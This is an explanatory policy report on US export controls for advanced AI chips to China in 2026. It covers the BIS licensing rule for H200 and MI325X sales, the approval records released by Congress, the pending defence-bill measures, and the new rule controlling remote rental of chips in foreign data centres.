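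BIS put the decision into the EAR on 15 January 2026. Under the rule, it reviews licence applications case by case for chips below two limits: a TPP of 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second. DRAM bandwidth measures how fast the processor can exchange data with its memory.

Nvidia lists the H200 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

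That is about 75% of the limit. The next table compares it with AMD's chip and with the B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation.

| Chip | TPP | DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,920 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 or more | 8,000 | No |

The MI325X is less than 1% below the TPP limit, which suggests that BIS chose the limit to fit it. A chip has to meet both the TPP and memory bandwidth limits, so one with a slower processor but very fast memory would still face a presumption of denial.

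Besides meeting the limits, the exporter has to make a series of certifications. Without them, BIS applies the old presumption of denial.

#### Sales and supply in the United States

The exporter must show that the total TPP it sends to China and Macau will be no more than 50% of the total it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. BIS counts each product separately, from its first US shipments to the date of the application. Suppose Nvidia had shipped 1.2 million H200s for use in the United States. Its limit for China and Macau would be:

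1,200,000 × 15,832 × 50% ≈ 9.5 billion TPP, or 600,000 H200s

This cap makes it pointless to design a chip only for China, as Nvidia did with the A800 and H20, because a chip with no American sales would have a limit of zero. BIS also says the policy covers only products that were on sale in the United States when it published the rule.

The cap does less to preserve the American lead than the 50% figure suggests. It counts sales since the product's launch, so China's allowance can include half the number of H200s that American companies bought in 2024 and 2025. However, the cap compares sales of only one model, and American companies are also buying newer chips that China cannot get.

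The exporter must also certify that its sales to China will not delay American orders for any of its advanced chips beyond normal waiting times. It must show that making the chips for China will not use foundry capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for American users.

Nvidia would find this condition hard to meet if it were read strictly. TSMC makes the H200 and Blackwell chips with closely related production methods, so a line that makes H200s for China could often make chips for an American customer instead. The condition is much easier to meet for chips already in stock.

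#### Screening the buyer's customers

The exporter has to describe how the buyer will check its cloud customers and secure its building. It must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons purposes, and that no company on the Entity List will get remote access.

The exporter must also give BIS a list of intended cloud customers that are located in China, Macau or six other countries, including Russia and Iran, or that have an ultimate parent based there. For a company the size of Alibaba, the list could be very long and change every day.

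If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also verify that neither the buyer nor its cloud customers will transfer model weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the licence, unless BIS agrees. Alibaba runs a cloud business and publishes the weights of many of its models. Taken literally, this condition would require Alibaba to get BIS's permission before publishing a model trained on licensed H200s. It is unclear whether BIS interprets it this way, or how it would find out which chips Alibaba had used.

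Nvidia has to make these promises about companies it does not control. BIS says it will routinely check the certifications, but Nvidia's American sales are much easier to check than what happens inside a data centre in Inner Mongolia.

#### Testing in the United States

Before each shipment leaves the country, an independent laboratory has to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application says. The laboratory tests a sample from each batch for total processing performance, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and link speed. It must be headquartered in the United States, test the chips there, and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time, and the exporter then loses access to case-by-case review until it finds another.

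The tests would catch a manufacturer that shipped a better chip under an old name. They can't show where the chips go afterwards.

### Why do the chips pass through the United States?

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the easier standard covers only exports from the United States, as Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes. Nvidia therefore has to bring the chips to the United States, have them tested and then export them to China.

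This detour also lets the government collect its 25%. Trump imposed a tariff on certain advanced chips the day after BIS announced the rule, using Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which allows tariffs on imports that threaten national security. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) says the tariff uses the same performance thresholds as the rule. Trump exempted chips for American data centres and several other domestic uses, so the tariff falls mainly on chips bound for other countries.

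The importer of an H200 with a declared value of $20,000 owes $5,000 when the chip enters the United States, whether or not China later lets it in.

The tariff avoids the most obvious legal problem with the 15% plan, because the Constitution allows taxes on imports but not on exports. A court might still ask whether it is in effect an export tax, since the government requires the chips to pass through the United States and exempts most chips that stay there. But the government can now cite a statute and a published tariff, whereas in August 2025 it had only an understanding with two companies.

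Charging for licensed sales weakens the security argument for controlling them. A 25% tariff does not make the H200 safer if the chip is too dangerous to sell to China, and if it is safe enough, the tariff only makes an American product less competitive with Huawei's. The tariff makes more sense as a way to raise money from a trade the government had already decided to allow.

### What did BIS approve?

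BIS normally keeps licence applications confidential, but on 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish records on Nvidia's and AMD's applications for China. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips and BIS approved more than 879,000.

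The approvals run from December 2025 to May 2026. The next table groups the largest published entries by parent company, using figures from EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | – | 75,000 |
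| DiDi | – | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | – | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | – | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 | – | 4,000 |

BIS seems to have limited how many chips each buyer could get from each supplier, since the figure of 75,000 recurs. ByteDance and Tencent got twice as many as Alibaba because they had subsidiaries with approval to buy from AMD as well.

BIS approved about 26% of the 3.4 million chips that companies had asked to export. It did not necessarily refuse the rest, since some applications may still have been pending. The cap tied to American sales may also have held the total down. Exporting all 3.4 million would have required American sales with twice as much TPP, equal to 6.8 million chips of the same models.

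Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, took the approval rate as a sign that BIS had been selective, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, thought BIS had approved the licences with little scrutiny. BIS replied that several agencies had taken part in the decisions.

Much of the criticism concerned the buyers. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are all on the Defense Department's list of alleged Chinese military companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Together they had approval for 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said this raised doubts about whether the Commerce Department had carried out a serious security review.

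The Defense Department's list is separate from the Entity List and does not require BIS to refuse a licence. The department added some of the buyers only after BIS had approved chip sales to them. Still, the January rule requires exporters to confirm that no military end user is involved, and it is hard to see how BIS could accept that confirmation for a company that the Defense Department was about to call military.

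Mast also said that Nvidia's applications named two suspected smuggling fronts, Maginfra and New Matrix. The *New York Times* had reported that both had empty offices and links to companies under US sanctions. Mast did not say whether BIS had approved sales involving them. Every application had listed the risk of diversion as "low", which suggests the rating did little to separate safe buyers from risky ones.

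### How many chips reached China?

The records describe the sales as "Approved, not shipped". They date from 11 May 2026, so they do not show what companies delivered later.

Colette Kress, who became Nvidia's interim chief executive when Jensen Huang resigned in November, said that the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's Hopper generation in the quarter ending 25 October. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, that would be about 96,000 chips. She added that Nvidia was no longer shipping them and had left them out of its forecast, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

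Kress gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent. Nvidia had come under heavy political pressure over smuggling. The Chinese government was also keeping most of the chips out, which gave Nvidia a simpler reason to stop.

About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November, according to two people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000. Hong Kong counts as China under the EAR, so the chips had already made the trip that required a US licence, but they still needed Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Hong Kong does not have the electricity to run them, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

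The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If $2.4 billion had paid for all those chips, each would have cost $4,000, far below any plausible price. Nvidia may have sold many of them in earlier quarters, or the estimate may be too high. BIS had approved 879,868 chips by May, but at least 300,000 of those were AMD's, which leaves fewer than 600,000 for Nvidia.

In July 2026 the technology publication The Information reported that Chinese officials had told companies they could get permission to buy limited quantities of the H200 for training models. The total might be fewer than 200,000 chips, and officials wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for running the models.

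This policy makes sense for a government that wants both better AI and its own chip industry. Chinese chips are weakest at training, so an H200 is most valuable there. Running finished models is easier, and doing it on Chinese chips brings customers to companies such as Huawei.

Chinese companies wanted more chips than Beijing would let them buy. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the export controls. If each card has a total processing performance (TPP) below 2,400, the order would provide at most about 455,000 H100-equivalents. The cards cost more than $35 billion at list price, many times what Nvidia earned from licensed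 H200s in its latest quarter.

### The argument for selling

Supporters of the sales want Chinese developers to keep using American technology. A company that trains its models on Nvidia chips writes its software for CUDA, and would have to rewrite and retest much of it to move to Huawei later. Every sale by Nvidia is also a sale that a Chinese competitor does not get. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said in the agency's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that controlled H200 sales would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem".

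Huang made the same case for years. In 2025 he valued the Chinese AI market at about $50 billion and said half the world's AI researchers were Chinese. In April 2026 he called conceding the market "a disservice to our country", as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports.

The weakness in this argument is that Beijing also decides which chips Chinese companies use. It has rationed the H200 and reserved work for domestic chips, so licences alone can't secure the market for American sellers. CUDA may remain dominant in training for some years, but the RTX Pro orders suggest Chinese companies will use Nvidia's software even without licensed chips.

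Nvidia's recent results undercut another of the supporters' arguments, that Chinese revenue pays for American research. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, about 2% of it from licensed sales to China. It spent $9.2 billion on operating expenses, which include research, and still made an operating profit of $77.5 billion, so it could have paid for the same research without selling any H200s to China. The argument was stronger in earlier years, when Nvidia was much smaller and China accounted for a larger share of its revenue, and it may still have some force for AMD.

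### The argument against

Opponents base their case on China's shortage of computing power. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, and an MI325X has about a third more, so the approved chips amount to at least 880,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than all the Ascend 910C chips that Huawei had sold by March 2026, which Epoch AI's figures put at about 690,000. The 3.4 million chips that companies requested would have given China about twice as much computing power as OpenAI uses.

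The Council on Foreign Relations made a similar comparison, estimating that 3 million H200s would exceed China's domestic production until at least 2028. Both comparisons probably understate the benefit to China because they leave out the H200's better memory and software.

Rasgon called the H200 shipments "a rounding error" compared with the size of the market. They are a tiny share of Nvidia's revenue, but they could still matter a great deal for security because China has perhaps a tenth of the world's AI computing power.

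The number of chips delivered matters more than the number approved. If about 100,000 have reached companies in mainland China, the sales have added roughly one more data centre like Huawei's at Horinger. That helps a few developers but does not close the gap with the United States. If Beijing released the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, the effect would be several times larger, and BIS could do little to stop the release because the chips have already left the United States.

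On computing power, the case against large sales is stronger than the case for them. The January rule set limits, but China received so few chips in 2026 mainly because Beijing wanted to protect its own industry. That is a poor safeguard for the United States, because Beijing can drop that policy whenever it decides it needs the chips more.

### Will Congress limit the sales?

BIS can change its review policy without asking Congress, as it did in January. Members of both parties have tried to limit that power by adding three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

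The AI Overwatch Act would affect licensing most directly, by barring sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). BIS already reviews applications for these chips under a presumption of denial, but a future rule could quickly soften that policy. The bill would remove BIS's discretion to approve applications during the ban.

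The ban would not cover the H200, so BIS could keep approving it case by case. An earlier version, which Mast's committee approved in January 2026, would have let Congress review and block individual licences, much as it can with arms sales.

The Chip Security Act deals with smuggling. As introduced in 2025, it would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location and would require exporters to report signs of diversion. The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking equipment.

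*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's objections in July, when lawmakers moved to put the three measures into the defence bill. The House passed its version on 22 July. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee and the last senior lawmaker whose agreement the sponsors needed, agreed on 3 December.

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass it within days. As of 9 December, it was not yet law, and Nvidia could still sell Blackwell chips to China if BIS licensed them.

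## When does renting out chips abroad need a licence?

BIS will almost certainly refuse to let a Chinese company import Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Until 19 November 2026, the company could rent the same chips abroad and use them over the internet, generally without anyone needing a licence. Since then, suppliers and data-centre operators have needed one if they know that the chips will serve a data centre providing more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power (about 758 H100s) to companies from Macau or a D:5 country, such as China.

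### Why was renting not an export?

In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion, a written answer about how its rules apply, on grid and cloud computing. It concluded that providing computing capacity this way was not subject to the EAR and reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). When someone in Beijing runs a program on a server in Tokyo, the chips stay in Tokyo. Similarly, BIS held that letting a foreigner remotely use software on American servers was not an export if the user could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

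This mattered much more once BIS began to restrict AI chips. From late 2023, a company in Singapore needed a licence to receive even a single H100 if its parent was based in China, but it could rent thousands from a Singaporean company without a licence.

In May 2025 BIS warned that suppliers might need a licence if they knew a data centre would train AI models on behalf of Chinese companies for weapons or military-intelligence purposes. Ordinary commercial training was still allowed. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by August 2026 BIS was mapping how Chinese AI companies legally rented Nvidia chips abroad. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had drawn attention to the practice.

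### What does the new rule control?

The rule adds section 744.24 to the EAR. This section controls the chips inside the data centre and does not redefine renting as an export. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers the chips within a foreign country needs a licence if they know that the data centre will provide a "significant" volume of computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that this will happen. Wiley Rein concludes that BIS has narrowed its old position on cloud computing without abandoning it.

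The control depends on where the customer is headquartered. BIS applies it to data centres "wherever located", although Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes it as covering data centres in countries under US arms embargoes. It also covers indirect access, so an operator cannot avoid it by renting to a reseller that it knows will supply a Chinese company. BIS expects operators and exporters to investigate who owns their customers.

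The control covers chips in 3A090, computers in 4A090, and products BIS lists elsewhere that meet the same performance thresholds. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory sold separately. Morrison Foerster notes that a foreign-made server containing a covered US chip is still subject to the control, because the usual allowance for small amounts of US content does not apply.

BIS reviews applications case by case, which for Blackwell chips is more lenient than the presumption of denial for sales to China. BIS could therefore let a Chinese company rent chips that it would not let the company buy. This has some logic, since an operator can cut off a customer but Nvidia cannot take back a chip it has sold.

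#### How much computing power is "significant"?

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold converts as follows:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

Fewer chips are enough if they are more powerful.

| Chip | TPP | Approximate number needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,920 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 or more | 334 or fewer |

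A cluster of 758 H100s is useful for research but small by the standards of leading developers. If it ran at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed, it would perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. At that rate, it could train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, in about 12 days, but would need about four years to train Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024. The threshold therefore lets providers rent out enough chips for a good deal of ordinary work without a licence, but not enough to train a leading model in a reasonable time.

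BIS added up the computing power of "linked data centers" to stop operators from staying below the threshold by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two linked sites with 400 H100s each for the same Chinese customer would together exceed the threshold. They would not exceed it if they were unlinked, but they would then be much less useful for training one large model.

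#### What are commercial recommender systems?

Online shops and social networks use recommender systems to choose which products or videos to show each person. These systems can need thousands of AI chips. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems because it does not consider them a comparable threat to national security. A Chinese-owned shopping app could therefore rent 5,000 H100s abroad to rank its products without anyone needing a licence under section 744.24.

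The exception is probably the easiest part of the rule to abuse, because it depends on what the customer does with the chips, and the same H100 can both rank videos and train a language model. An operator may be able to infer which job the chips are doing from how they communicate and how much power they draw, but a customer that controls its own software has ways to disguise its work.

### An Indian data centre with a Chinese-owned customer

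Suppose that in December 2026 an Indian cloud company buys 2,000 H100s for a data centre near Mumbai, planning to rent them to Indian banks and universities. Nvidia's distributor can ship them without a licence because India is not on the list of destinations that require one and the distributor knows of no restricted customer or use.

In March 2027 the Indian subsidiary of a Chinese phone maker asks to rent 1,000 of the chips to train a voice assistant. Their combined performance is:

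1,000 × 15,832 = 15,832,000 TPP

This is above the threshold. The chips would stay in the same racks, but the EAR treat a change of end use within a foreign country as a transfer. The Indian company therefore needs a licence before it provides the service, even though the chips needed none to enter India. The distributor did nothing wrong if it didn't know of the plan when it shipped the chips. If the Indian company had told the distributor about the phone maker in December, the distributor would have needed a licence for the original shipment.

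The table shows when a licence is needed, assuming that the phone maker's subsidiary is the data centre's only customer from a D:5 country or Macau.

| What the Indian company does | TPP | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Rents the subsidiary 700 H100s | 11,082,400 | No |
| Rents it 1,000 H100s for training | 15,832,000 | Yes |
| Rents it 400 H100s at each of two linked sites | 12,665,600 | Yes |
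| Rents it 400 H100s at each of two unlinked sites | 6,332,800 per site | No |
| Rents it 1,000 H100s only for a commercial recommender system | 15,832,000 | No |
| Sells it one H100 | 15,832 | Yes, under the older rule on Chinese-owned buyers |

Serving the phone maker could also complicate the Indian company's later purchases. BIS describes the control as applying to items destined for a data centre that provides significant computing power to such customers. Read literally, that includes chips meant for the data centre's other customers. If the Indian company ordered another 3,000 H100s for hospitals, a distributor that knew about the phone maker's contract would seem to need a licence for all 3,000.

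The company could reduce this risk by putting its Chinese-owned customers in a separate facility that is not linked to the others. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether to do this.

### What happens to existing services?

Some data centres were already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies when BIS published the rule. They have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions".

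That threat is unusual because breaking a licence requirement normally exposes a company to penalties for the violation itself. This may be because a data centre that carries on as before may not be making any new transfer. BIS can still stop it from buying more American chips. That would seriously harm a growing cloud company, but an operator that plans no more purchases might accept the risk.

Qualifying shipments already in transit when the rule took effect get a shorter grace period and can be completed by 21 December 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the chip research firm of that name.

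### Why do five more countries need a licence?

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. This requirement depends on the destination and has no minimum quantity, so a Malaysian data centre needs a licence to receive a single H100 even if all its customers are Malaysian.

BIS exempted chips from the licence requirement if they are going to companies that are headquartered in the United States or have an ultimate parent there, and if the supplier meets certain reporting requirements. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a local competitor has to apply for one.

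The exclusion favours American companies commercially, but it also has a security rationale, since US officials can more easily demand records from a company with an American parent and punish it for breaking the rules. BIS did not extend the exclusion to the remote-access control, so the American company would still need a licence to rent more than 12,000,000 TPP to a Chinese AI developer from its Malaysian site.

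Governments also have a reason to help enforce the rule. BIS threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion, and said it could add foreign companies and individuals involved in evasion to the Entity List.

### The Megaspeed case

BIS released the rule while the investigation of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, was in the news. According to Macau Daily Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the previous week after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive. The executive, Alice Huang, had run Megaspeed. Johnson cites reports that she helped broker $12 billion of chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, and that some of the chips may have gone to China.

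The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) confirmed the investigation in a joint statement on 16 November, the same day as the rule. In May 2025, Commerce had asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June. That month, American and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. AFP reported that the affair exposed divisions within the Trump administration (The Express Tribune, *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports*, 2026).

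Singapore had begun its own investigation in February 2025 into possible false declarations about server purchases. Greenwood and Cameron report in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* that Singapore's government has said the investigation into Alice Huang is not about espionage. Megaspeed told them she left the company in August 2025.

The suspicion in this case is that chips physically went to restricted destinations, so the case supports the five-country requirement more directly than it supports the control on renting. At least four months passed between the start of the American investigation in 2024 and the request for Nvidia's records. If sales to Singapore had needed a licence then, officials could have held up further deliveries while they investigated.

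### Can BIS enforce the rule?

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said the rule would close loopholes that China had exploited for years, in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Others doubt that BIS has the means to enforce it. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) raises that problem, along with concerns about the choice of countries and the cost of compliance.

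The Departments of Commerce and Justice say that under the Trump administration, prosecutors have charged 17 defendants in six investigations into the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of chips. They also say that financial penalties for export control violations have increased eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration.

These figures show that officials can build smuggling cases, but they are weaker evidence that officials can police rentals, because counting chips does not show who has used them. Large-scale renting does leave contracts, invoices and network logs, and the operator usually has a fixed address. A big cloud company that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips has a strong reason to keep those records accurate. The rule will probably work better against such companies than against small operators that use shell companies as customers.

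It also does nothing about chips already smuggled into China. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis estimates restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached the country. That would be more than a million chips if they were all H100s in servers drawing about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. Grunewald and Fist estimated that more than 100,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, which is far fewer even allowing for the shorter period. If SemiAnalysis is even roughly right, closing off rentals will limit China's computing power by less than supporters hope.

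### Is the threshold clear?

Operators need to know whether to count computing power separately for each customer or add it up across customers. BIS's overview refers to computing power supplied to "an entity" from a D:5 country or Macau, while Morrison Foerster describes a total supplied to "companies". The difference matters to a data centre with ten Chinese customers that rent 100 H100s each, because together they exceed the threshold, though none comes near it alone. The word "aggregate" supports adding them up, and a cautious operator would do so. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding up computing power as key issues for companies to raise with BIS.

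TPP also measures how fast chips can compute, so it doesn't account for how long a customer rents them. A customer that rents 800 H100s for an afternoon uses far less computing than one that rents 700 for a year, yet only the first is above 12,000,000 TPP. A limit based on total operations would match the risk from training more closely. But an operator can check the number of chips before signing a contract, while it could count operations only as the customer used the chips.

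This kind of uncertainty can be expensive. SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Some of that is the rule's intended effect, and some of the delayed business may resume if BIS grants licences.

BIS could have settled some of these questions by consulting companies beforehand, but it made the rule effective at once and invited comments until 19 January 2027. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super Intelligence" is the term that a presidential order requires agencies to use for AI.) *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations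 had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. Being written outside BIS does not make the rule invalid, but BIS has the staff who know how exporters apply such definitions.

### Were earlier rentals legal?

The most serious legal dispute concerns data centres that served Chinese companies before November 2026. Morrison Foerster says the rule contains "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of those arrangements. An operator could face an investigation over contracts it thought were lawful when it signed them.

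The 2009 and 2014 opinions give operators a good defence. Wiley Rein states that, before the new rule, US export controls did not bar data centres from giving remote access to customers in places where shipping the chips would have required a licence. BIS also created a new control and gave existing services 90 days to apply, which suggests that those services had not already needed a licence.

The government's best reply is that the opinions covered the service of providing computing power, but not every shipment of the chips used to provide it. A supplier could have needed a licence under the 2023 rule on Chinese-owned buyers if it knew that a foreign data centre was a front and that a Chinese company would own or control the servers. The May 2025 warning also put companies on notice about military uses. Those arguments could succeed against particular companies, but they are weak grounds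 for treating all earlier rentals as suspect.

### What about data centres in the United States?

A Chinese company can still use Nvidia chips in data centres in the United States. Rogelberg (2026), in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*, reports that the Commerce Department has allowed this under both Biden and Trump. Section 744.24 applies to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. Shipping a chip from an American distributor to a data centre in Virginia is none of these, whoever rents the chip afterwards.

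The gap is less dangerous than the one BIS closed, because the chips are hard to divert and American authorities can search the data centre or order it to cut off a customer. But a model trained in Virginia is as useful to a Chinese developer as one trained in Malaysia, and the developer can take the weights home unless another rule prevents it. The exemption is hard to justify if the aim is to keep Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips.

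The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act so that BIS could control remote access to listed items without having to establish that the chips were exported or transferred. That could give BIS a firmer basis for regulating existing services abroad, and perhaps data centres in the United States. The bill is separate from the three chip measures that lawmakers put into the annual defence bill.
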